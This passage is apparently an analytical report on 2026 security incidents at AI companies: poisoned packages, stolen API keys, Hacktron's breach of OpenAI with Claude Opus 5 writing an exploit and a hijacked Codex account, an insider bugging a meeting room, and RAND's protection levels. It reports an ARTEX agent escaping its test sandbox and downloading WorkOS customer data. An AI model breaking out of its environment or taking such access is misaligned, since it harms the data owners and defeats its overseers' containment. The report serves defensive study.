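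The messages may matter more than the salaries, because employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models in them, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so a dramatic finding is good for its business. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, nevertheless judged the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software better.

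A breach at a supplier can also expose the API keys that customers use to access a provider's models. On 16 October, an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode, which makes a programming agent. OpenCode's Console service stores customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the intruder may have obtained the keys of 1.4% of the service's users. OpenCode connected the break-in to a large distillation attack. The providers' own systems were not breached, but anyone with a stolen key can send requests as the customer, at the customer's expense.

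WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, three more companies that serve software developers, had disclosed break-ins by 4 November. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) describes them as part of a wave of attacks in which hackers steal access tokens for AI services or use AI tools to work faster.

A security researcher was testing ARTEX, an open-source tool whose AI agents carry out attacks largely on their own, when an agent escaped its isolated environment and entered an internal sales application at WorkOS, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The application was reachable from the internet and accepted an easily guessed development credential, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre*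 (2026). The agent downloaded customers' contact details along with sales and support correspondence. The researcher came forward and said he had deleted the data. Neither Help Net Security nor Origo names a frontier AI provider among the affected customers.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest protection against a poisoned update is to pin each library, so that a company's systems install only a chosen version until somebody decides to change it. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version instead. Customers who used LiteLLM's own ready-made server package were safe because it pinned its components. The system that published LiteLLM, however, had not pinned Trivy. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's version number and checksum. A checksum is a value computed from a file's contents, and it stops matching if anyone alters the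 file.

A company that pins its packages and never updates them misses fixes for known flaws. A cooldown is a compromise in which the installer ignores any version released less than, say, three days ago. The poisoned LiteLLM versions were available for less than three hours and the Telnyx ones for less than four, so a three-day delay would have kept out both. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which some update tools make by default. A cooldown relies on someone finding the problem during the wait. Specialists scan new packages for this purpose, but FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack only because it had installed the poisoned version and its machine crashed. If every company waited three days, fewer attacks would be discovered by accident in that time.

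Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. LiteLLM's old key for publishing on PyPI worked until someone replaced it. LiteLLM and Telnyx later adopted an arrangement in which PyPI issues a short-lived key for each release. This doesn't stop an intruder who is inside the publishing system during a release, so LiteLLM also decided to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, where a compromised scanner would have no access to the publishing key. Speed also matters. Microsoft described an attacker whose AI agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for leaked keys to stealing data.

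Some keys have to last longer, such as those a customer's software uses to call an AI model every day. After the OpenCode breach, security specialists advised customers to restrict each key to one project and set a spending limit. A thief can still use such a key, but a low limit makes it much less useful for distillation, which requires a large number of the model's answers.

A provider can apply the same principle to its suppliers and give each one only the access and information its task requires. A company that grades answers about medicine doesn't need to know which unreleased model produced them, or how the customer names its servers. But contractors who understand the purpose of a task often do it better. Splitting work among several suppliers would reduce what each one knows, but the provider would have more companies to check. For Mythos, the tightest limit would have been to give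 fewer people access, but this conflicted with Anthropic's aim of getting many important programs repaired quickly.

Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use the model. Addresses follow patterns, appear in logs and are seen by many people, so a company has to assume that outsiders will learn them. The server therefore needs to check, for every request, who is asking and whether that account may use that particular model. If Bloomberg's account is right, a contractor's access opened a model that the contractor's job did not cover, and such a check would have blocked the request even though the address had been guessed correctly. A weak credential undermines the check, as WorkOS found when its sales application accepted one that was easy to guess.

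When these measures fail, the damage depends on how soon someone notices. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, and the company shut off their access the same day. It kept the affected business programs off until their makers confirmed the repairs. WorkOS took five days to discover its intruder, and by then the download was complete. The Mythos group said it was still using the model two weeks after gaining access.

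## Two break-ins at OpenAI, in 2023 and 2026

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's AI technology. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron gained access to employees' accounts and the company's internal code through OpenAI's forum for users. They reported the flaws to OpenAI the same day and published their account in September.

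### The stolen discussions of 2023

The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to the Times, which relied on two unnamed people. The hacker took know-how, which Woollacott calls product secrets in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Nobody has published what the messages contained, so outsiders cannot judge the damage. Such discussions can be valuable to a competitor because engineers explain why they chose a method and which attempts failed, and finished code rarely shows either.

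OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

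OpenAI had a better reason for not telling the public than for not calling the police. Customers had no passwords to change or cards to cancel. But OpenAI was judging who the hacker was without help from the agency best placed to find out, and even a private individual can sell or pass on what he has taken.

Some employees worried that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way, and questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company was not doing enough to prevent such thefts. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company replied that his security concerns had not led to it. OpenAI also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the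 board about it before he joined.

### From an uploaded picture to the internal code

The break-in of 25 July 2026 came four days after OpenAI announced that its own AI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron had been looking for flaws at frontier AI companies for some months. *Hacking OpenAI*, which they signed with their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), traces the break-in from the user forum to OpenAI's main code repository.

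The forum runs on Discourse, discussion software made by another company. Discourse used an open-source library to decode images in one particular format, and the forum's copy had a flaw that let a specially made image run an attacker's commands on the server. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not labelled the change as a security fix. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, explains that the change therefore never reached the older version that the forum used. Waiting a few days to install updates would have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM, but the forum had gone without a repair for months.

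Control of the forum server gave the researchers only a public discussion site. A separate fault in OpenAI's login system let them move from there into forum users' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Several of these users were OpenAI employees, and one had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code, so the researchers did not have to break into GitHub. They instructed the employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The change was harmless and served only as proof of their access.

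All this took less than 72 hours from the initial discovery. The researchers had control of the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July, sent OpenAI a first report between 08:00 and 10:00, made the pull request in the afternoon and stopped at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report, that it had fixed its side. Discourse had a fix ready on 27 July and published a warning to operators of other forums the next day. It also began processing images in an isolated environment, so that a future flaw in the library would give an attacker much less access.

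### How single sign-on spread the damage

Single sign-on lets people use one account for several services. When someone chooses to sign in to the forum with OpenAI, they first go to OpenAI's login service. The service checks their identity and, without sharing their password, sends the forum a token, a piece of data that confirms who they are.

With this arrangement, employees have fewer passwords to reuse or lose, and a company can shut a departing employee out of every service at once. But every connected service holds tokens that an intruder can steal, and the damage depends on what those tokens permit. A forum's token has to identify the user who is writing, but it does not have to allow anyone to open that user's chats or run their programming agent.

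OpenAI tightened the permissions of its forum tokens and revoked the affected sessions, according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*, so the tokens had evidently permitted too much. Press accounts disagree on how the researchers obtained them. India TV reports that the tokens were captured from people signing in through the forum, while Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they were taken from the forum's database. In both accounts, a server that OpenAI used for public discussion held tokens that gave access to private accounts.

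In *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 stresses that the login fault was OpenAI's own and independent of the flaw in Discourse. If OpenAI had only waited for Discourse to repair the forum, anyone who later broke in by another route could have used the login fault.

The employee's Codex account made matters worse, because people connect such accounts to many other services. 李 lists GitHub, Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive as possible connections. An intruder who takes over the AI account may gain access to all of them, so the article recommends protecting an agent's credentials almost as strictly as an administrator's. A company can also limit the connections themselves. If an employee's agent could read only the code its current task required, an intruder using the stolen account could read only that code.

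### What the AI models did and what people did

The Hacker News wrote that the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to chain the two flaws together. According to Hacktron's own account, people chose the route of attack. The three researchers suspected that the forum's login could lead further into OpenAI's systems, decided to attack the forum through a component rather than through Discourse itself, and noticed that it handled one picture format unusually. They then asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to inspect the library for that format, and it found that security fixes were missing. Tom's Hardware credits people with finding the outdated library and mentions Opus 4.8 only for its later failure, but Hacktron's account is the better source on this point.

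Opus 4.8 could not write a program that reliably exploited the flaw. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and it produced a working exploit in three hours, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), in *Апогей: модели Anthropic взломали OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers carried out the rest of the attack by hand, except for the pull request, which they had OpenAI's own Codex write.

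Trent concludes that headlines about Claude hacking OpenAI are incomplete, since people picked the target and OpenAI had left the login fault open. That is fair about blame but understates Opus 5's contribution. Without a working exploit, the researchers could not have taken control of the forum or used the login fault.

### How far the researchers got

The researchers say that they neither studied nor downloaded OpenAI's code, and that they chose a pull request because it proved their access without showing them anything secret. The evidence for this is largely their own word, but two later events support it. OpenAI asked them to remove the link to the pull request from their account, which suggests that the pull request was genuine. It later made Hacktron a partner, which it would probably not have done if its records had shown that the researchers copied code.

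No account describes any access to model weights. A thief with the same access could have searched the code for know-how, further flaws or forgotten passwords. It is unknown whether this would have led to the weights, because the researchers stopped. The case also does not show that an outsider could have altered ChatGPT. 李 cites a Wall Street Journal report that the team was able to submit changes to OpenAI's private software, but a careful reviewer might have rejected a malicious change.

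Hacktron also found the faulty library in Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several popular tools for building websites, so OpenAI's reliance on it was not unusual. However, 李 notes that most of the published detail and confirmation from companies concerns OpenAI.

### What a bug bounty buys

OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, the same month it told staff about the forum intrusion. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones.

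Hacktron received $6,500 on 1 September 2026. OpenAI said the payment was only for the login fault, because its rules expressly excluded testing the forum, which Discourse hosts. Such a rule is sensible because a company cannot freely invite people to attack someone else's servers. But criminals ignore these rules, and the route into OpenAI's code crossed the boundary between the forum and OpenAI's own systems. Researchers who obeyed the exclusion would have found it harder to show that the login fault mattered.

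The press coverage listed on Hacktron's *Media* page includes an article with a headline about whether the researchers went too far. They attacked an excluded forum, and they used an employee's account hours after sending in a report. They say they wanted to demonstrate the practical impact. A company may well give a theoretical warning less priority than a pull request in its own repository, but the employee whose account they used had not agreed to the demonstration.

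$6,500 is a tiny price for access to OpenAI's code. RAND estimates that a leading state can spend up to $10 million on a single standard operation, about 1,500 times as much. No realistic bounty can match what a state or a well-funded rival could offer, but it doesn't have to, because most people who report flaws would not sell them to criminals anyway. OpenAI is competing with other companies for these people's time, and other companies have paid far more. Jaiswal earned $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for flaws that let him run commands on their servers, according to Hacktron's *Harsh Jaiswal*. Pedhapati's team earned $170,000 from the web-hosting company Vercel, according to Hacktron's *Mohan Pedhapati*. The flaws differ, so these sums are only a rough guide to what OpenAI should have paid.

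If the researchers spent close to $3,000 on AI models, as the highest published estimate allows, the bounty left them about $1,170 each. Their larger reward was publicity, followed by a contract. Hacktron sells security testing, so publicity can make a small bounty worthwhile for it. An independent researcher with nothing to advertise has less reason to spend weeks testing OpenAI's security.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. In November 2026 it raised its maximum reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that OpenAI also engaged Hacktron to test its systems, with priority for connections to third-party services, and that Hacktron's researchers get broader access to OpenAI's most capable models for the work.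 On 2 November OpenAI announced a similar exercise with Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's business software the month before. Under a contract, the company and its testers can agree in advance which outside services to include and get the owners' permission. The drawback is that contracts involve only a few chosen firms, whereas anyone who notices a flaw can report it to a bounty programme.

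### Cheaper attacks

iXBT puts the cost of model use in the OpenAI break-in at under $3,000, along with a few hours of the researchers' time. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，OpenAI被Opus 5黑了！* (2026) speaks of only tens of dollars. The two may be counting different parts of the work. The higher figure is the safer one to use, and it is close to what Pedhapati spent on another project three months earlier. In April, he had an earlier Claude Opus write an exploit for the version of the Chrome browser built into the chat program Discord. It cost $2,283 and took a week, during which he spent about 20 hours helping the model out of dead ends, according to Hacktron's *Posts tagged with "research"*.

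Hacktron reached OpenAI's code in three days, on less than a third of the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for its second-weakest class of attacker. An ordinary criminal could have afforded the same attack but might not have had the skill to carry it out, because Hacktron's researchers were much more skilled than attackers in that class.

It is less clear how much skill an attacker still needs. Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up and a security hobbyist, pointed an OpenAI model at software used by the Ubuntu operating system, and within two hours it had found a flaw that could let hackers take over servers. Justicz told the story to Fernholz of TechCrunch, whose article *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* adds that Justicz spent about $5,000 finding several exploits. But Justicz had found a flaw in the same code before and knew where to look,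 just as Hacktron's team knew why a forum's login was worth attacking. Both cases are better evidence that AI makes experienced people faster than that it turns beginners into experts.

Hacktron concludes more broadly that companies used to be protected by the difficulty of turning a flaw into a reliable exploit, and that AI is removing this protection. The firm sells AI-based testing and so benefits from this claim, but its own experience in July supports it, since one model failed at a task that its successor completed within a day of release. Restricting the best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can slow this change only for a while. When Hacktron compared models on 15 known flaws in July, the most capable ones still led, but models that anyone can download were catching up fast.

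Defenders can use the same tools. According to Fernholz, OpenAI said that its cybersecurity model had found 948 potential problems in the core of the Linux operating system and 81 new flaws in Firefox. Someone has to check each finding, write a fix and get it onto the machines that run the software. The last step can be slow. A fix for the forum's picture library already existed but had not reached the forum.

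### When to disclose

Hacktron followed coordinated disclosure, the usual practice among researchers, in which the finder tells the company responsible, waits for a repair, and then publishes. The wait mattered because many other sites used the same library. Discourse warned operators on 28 July to rebuild their forums, and rootxharsh and colleagues dated their full account 13 September, 50 days after the break-in. Press coverage began on 17 September. The account gave other companies reason to check both their picture handling and their forum logins, and by then OpenAI had nothing left to lose from copycats.

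OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 break-in for more than a year, until the press reported it. Secrecy could have been justified while the way in remained open. After that, a short notice without technical detail would have carried little security risk and could have prompted other AI companies to check who could read their internal discussions. It would have embarrassed OpenAI and probably led to difficult questions from governments and investors.

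OpenAI's choice was consistent with its openness about the ChatGPT leak and the Mixpanel breach, which had both affected its users. The GDPR's duty to report breaches likewise covers personal data but not trade secrets. A test based on whether customers were affected leaves out everyone else who might be harmed if stolen know-how helps a hostile state or a careless competitor build a more capable model. OpenAI could have reduced part of that risk by reporting the theft to the FBI in confidence.

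The two break-ins also differed in who could decide to make them public. In 2026, Hacktron had found the flaws and stood to gain from publicizing the break-in, so OpenAI could influence the timing and details but could hardly have kept it secret permanently. A thief doesn't want that attention, and the victim is often the only other party that knows about the theft.

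## Insiders and stolen know-how: the listening device at OpenAI and earlier cases

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, who has since pleaded not guilty to secretly intercepting conversations. Employees already work in the building where OpenAI's researchers talk, so they could eavesdrop without having to break into a forum the way the 2023 hacker did.

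### The recorder behind the television

OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder on about 28 September and found its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, business deals and contacts with governments. Alfozan had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorised to enter the room or attend its meetings.

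The room had no camera at the time, but other cameras in the building showed him near it nearly a dozen times in September, according to the complaint cited in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). After the discovery, OpenAI added a camera to the room, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag in a different room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

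According to the complaint, he had also used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. Prosecutors say he asked it about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI firm, and with the Saudi communications ministry. An assistant that can search a company's calendars and messages saves an insider a lot of work, though a record of the questions can later help investigators.

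OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said, at the start of the inquiry, that it had "no indications" so far that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That list does not include spoken conversations, which a recorder would capture. Prosecutors later said they had found pictures on his phone of a "strategic partnership" document marked confidential, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

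### One charge and a wider suspicion

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October on one count of intercepting oral communications between about 28 September and 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* (2026). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, followed by three years of supervised release. To prove this charge, prosecutors do not have to show that he gave a recording to anyone.

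In November they told the court that his laptop held hundreds of audio files, with more than 160 hours of recordings. They alleged that dozens of the files captured OpenAI meetings during September, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government. He allegedly uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, used AI to make transcripts and renamed the files by content. If this is right, he had been recording for weeks before a routine check found the device. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, but Antena 3 describes it as rudimentary.

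A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to a prosecution filing reported in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, but his lawyer said he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November and no plan to flee. Prosecutors left the motive open, suggesting he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

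The defence portrays him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at a hearing on 24 November, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may hold confidential material for his work, and the US crime of trade-secret theft also requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

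Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release at that hearing on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Prosecutors had objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that by 3 December prosecutors had asked a judge to revoke the bond because of Alfozan's Saudi ties, while his lawyer said he was complying with its terms. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

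### Engineers who copied files

Prosecutors could prove what Linwei Ding took from Google because he left a trail of documents. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models. They contained no weights, but they were know-how in RAND's sense because a rival could have used them to build a better data centre for any model.

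According to the indictment, Ding pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it seem he was at work. Google became suspicious only in December 2023, after he had taken a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, an element prosecutors have so far not charged in Alfozan's case.

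In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI instead brought a civil suit against Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok model. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI, tried to hide the copying, and sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. A civil suit lets a company act within days and ask for an order that keeps a former employee away from related work. The company can also demand its files back, but the engineer will still know the methods he learned there.

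Rivals also use such suits against each other. Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft* reports that Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over its unreleased devices, and that OpenAI countersued. OpenAI accuses an engineer who spent six months at the company of sending himself dozens of documents before returning to Apple. Apple called the filing a distraction. The dispute concerns hardware rather than models, but here too a court has to separate a person's general skill from a former employer's secrets, because people remember what they learned when they change jobs.

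### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights on a small number of servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't restrict know-how this way, because the people who use it have to read, discuss and remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as an internal document and in its developers' heads. The company has to protect all three, because a thief needs only one of them.

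The study names four properties that determine how exposed an idea is. A short idea is easier to steal than a system of tens of thousands of lines of code. More people can leak an idea that many employees need. Where the idea is kept also matters, because a slide shown to management is open to different attacks than a file on a server. Finally, outsiders can work out some ideas, but not others, from the finished product. The study finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. For example, someone could have explained the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a phone call.

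Drawing partly on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and on follow-up interviews, the study lists 44 ways of getting at know-how, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as extracting a model's abilities through its answers
- human intelligence, such as bribery or seduction
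- access to data or networks, which includes wiretaps and other eavesdropping
- physical access to devices and buildings
- supply-chain attacks

Most of these methods come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The study adds six, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Eavesdropping was already on the list for weights, but it could only be one step in a longer operation to steal them, because they are terabytes of numbers. A recorded conversation can be enough to steal know-how.

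### What each level adds

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for methods, each matched to one of RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and assumes that the corresponding measures for weights are in place. A company may choose different levels for its weights and its methods, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

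Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and most of it is ordinary security such as strong passwords and a second login step. To protect know-how, it adds only software that monitors important computers and the network for intruders, a ban on automatic scripts in documents, and private copies of AI models for internal tests.

Level 2 is meant to stop individual professional attackers, and the company closes common security gaps throughout its operations. It encrypts the disks of any device that stores sensitive ideas, gives employees access according to their role, keeps secrets off insecure channels and follows a set procedure when someone leaves. Teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. The company also restricts training models on its own secrets, because a model could repeat them to someone outside the team.

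Level 3 should withstand criminal groups and insiders. The company replaces informal discretion with compartments, which are named groups of people cleared for particular secrets. Each compartment has its own confidentiality agreements, and technical measures limit what moves between compartments. The company labels and watermarks documents, controls screenshots, and bans personal devices and removable storage from research work. It screens new hires and uses software to look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee suddenly opening hundreds of files. RAND expects employees to notice the constraints at this level.

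Level 4 is designed to withstand the standard operations of leading states, and much of it concerns buildings and employees' private lives. Staff do secret work on networks with no internet connection and in soundproofed rooms shielded against radio signals. Opening the most sensitive material takes two people. Staff leave their own devices outside, pass a check on the way out, report certain relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. A company may also plant slightly different false details in each copy of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever had it.

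Level 5 could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The best-protected ideas stay in isolated, hardened facilities, and nobody can belong to more than one of the top compartments. Staff need a government-style clearance or an equivalent check, cannot do this work from home and might live on site. Each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers. Such facilities take years to build and may require government help.

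On this scale, the recorder at OpenAI seems to fall under level 3, which is meant to deal with insiders. But several measures directly relevant to hidden devices appear only at level 4, and they apply to secure research areas, while the recorder was in a room for executives. Radio monitoring, another level 4 measure, finds a bug that transmits but can miss one that only stores sound. Simpler steps would have helped more. A lock that checked each person's authority to enter would have kept out anyone not allowed in, and a camera in the room would have recorded the installation. The routine check worked, and running it more often would have shortened any period of recording.

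Ding's case is closer to what level 3 was written for. Software that looks only for known confidential files can miss text pasted into a new document, but behavioural monitoring should catch a year of uploads to a private account. Comparing his badge records with his login locations could also have exposed the false attendance.

### What secrecy costs research

Compartments limit how much one insider can steal, but also how much honest researchers can learn. Someone working on training data may spend months on a problem that a colleague in another compartment has already solved. RAND considers the level 5 rule against belonging to several compartments particularly hard to apply in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

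The experts disagreed about whether strict security is worth these drawbacks, though neither side generally denied the drawbacks or the threat. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, while most people from the intelligence services considered them essential against states. OpenAI's recorder is a concrete example in support of the intelligence side, although nothing so far shows that a state was behind it.

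The field has also developed through openness. Google's researchers published the transformer, which OpenAI's later models depend on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also became public through a paper. If both companies had guarded these ideas at level 4, each would probably have kept its lead for longer but learned less from others.

Companies can choose which ideas to protect by how long each is likely to stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks before rivals find them independently, while others stay valuable for years. It makes little sense to slow down several teams to protect a trick that rivals will discover next month. A method that would make a dangerous capability easier to achieve is different, because the harm from its release does not depend on the company's lead. The study leaves this choice to the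 companies, which know the commercial value of their ideas but have less reason to consider the harm to others.

### Employees who want to warn the public

Monitoring software can't easily distinguish an employee who copies test results to show a regulator that a model is dangerous from one who copies them for a rival. A strict rule against leaks prohibits both, so the company has a legitimate reason to investigate someone it may also find inconvenient.

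RAND places channels and protection for whistleblowers at level 2, among its measures against insider threats. This makes sense, because an employee with a trusted way to raise a concern has less reason to take documents home. But level 4 adds company review of publications and rules on social media. Without an exception for whistleblowers, an employee who thought the company was hiding a danger would need its permission to say so in public.

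OpenAI has already faced this conflict. In May 2024, Vox reported that under the company's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the company give different explanations for his dismissal that spring. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the evidence is in internal documents that the company has a reason to keep secret.

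OpenAI's position has merit, because if any employee could justify a leak by citing safety, a thief would have an easy excuse and colleagues could no longer speak freely in internal discussions. Critics can answer that a company should not be the only judge of which disclosures are improper, especially when they concern its own conduct.

An independent recipient would ease the conflict but not remove it. An employee could give a regulator or an outside auditor evidence that a model had failed a safety test without publishing the method used to train it. The recipient would need the expertise to assess the evidence and adequate security to protect it. Some warnings depend on the technical details that the company most wants to protect, and in those cases someone would still have to weigh the warning against the company's interest in secrecy.

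### Suspicion by nationality

The US Department of Justice put "Saudi National Arrested" in the headline of its first statement on the case, and the US attorney spoke of national security in the statement. The next day, Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026) pointed out that the complaint did not allege that any government had directed Alfozan. About five weeks later, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he was a foreign agent. After the judge remarked that there was no spy story, KQED still published *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

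Some of the reported contacts could have an innocent explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. The Saudi communications minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. Visiting officials would seek out such a person, so the contact proves little by itself. His alleged questions to Codex about confidential meetings with the same ministry are more specific, because they concern what he did with his access.

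The United States made this mistake before with the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter economic espionage. Several cases against academics of Chinese origin collapsed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. The department ended the programme the next month and acknowledged that it had fed a perception of bias. Ding's conviction shows that the threat of espionage was real, but it is not evidence against the thousands of other Chinese engineers at American companies.

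Nationality is a poor filter for insider threats, although security teams cannot ignore foreign connections altogether, because states sometimes use family ties or patriotism to recruit people abroad. Prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of helping Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi, left the US before prosecutors could charge him. Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted in 2022, was a US citizen, so a company that watched only its foreign staff would have missed him.

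Broad suspicion would also hurt AI companies, which recruit researchers from all over the world. The US government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, so applying RAND's level 5 literally would exclude many of the researchers whose ideas it is meant to protect. Employees who expect colleagues to suspect them may also hesitate to tell the security team when a foreign official approaches them, which the team needs to know. Locks, access lists and checks on unusual copying avoid much of this problem if they apply to everyone, including the executives whose conference room somebody bugged.

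## Theft of model weights: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

OpenAI reported no sign that Alfozan had taken model weights, and prosecutors have not accused him of it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from any company that keeps its best models private. Bengio and colleagues found no such case up to December 2025, and none has been confirmed in the main break-ins of 2026. The Discord group sent requests to Claude Mythos but did not obtain its weights, and Anthropic said Cathedral's agents had not reached any weights.

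Alper is less absolute in the Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reporting few known cases of malicious actors taking weights. Alper reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights, and about their defences. Companies rarely publish failed attempts and may not notice a successful one, so the public record could miss a theft.

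The best-known loss of weights is the leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers who applied for them, and within days someone posted a copy that anyone could download. Mistral had a similar leak in early 2024, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the company had given the file to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems. The leaks are evidence that it is hard to control a file that many people have, but we can infer little from them about how well a closed provider's servers would withstand an attack.

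### How RAND derived its levels

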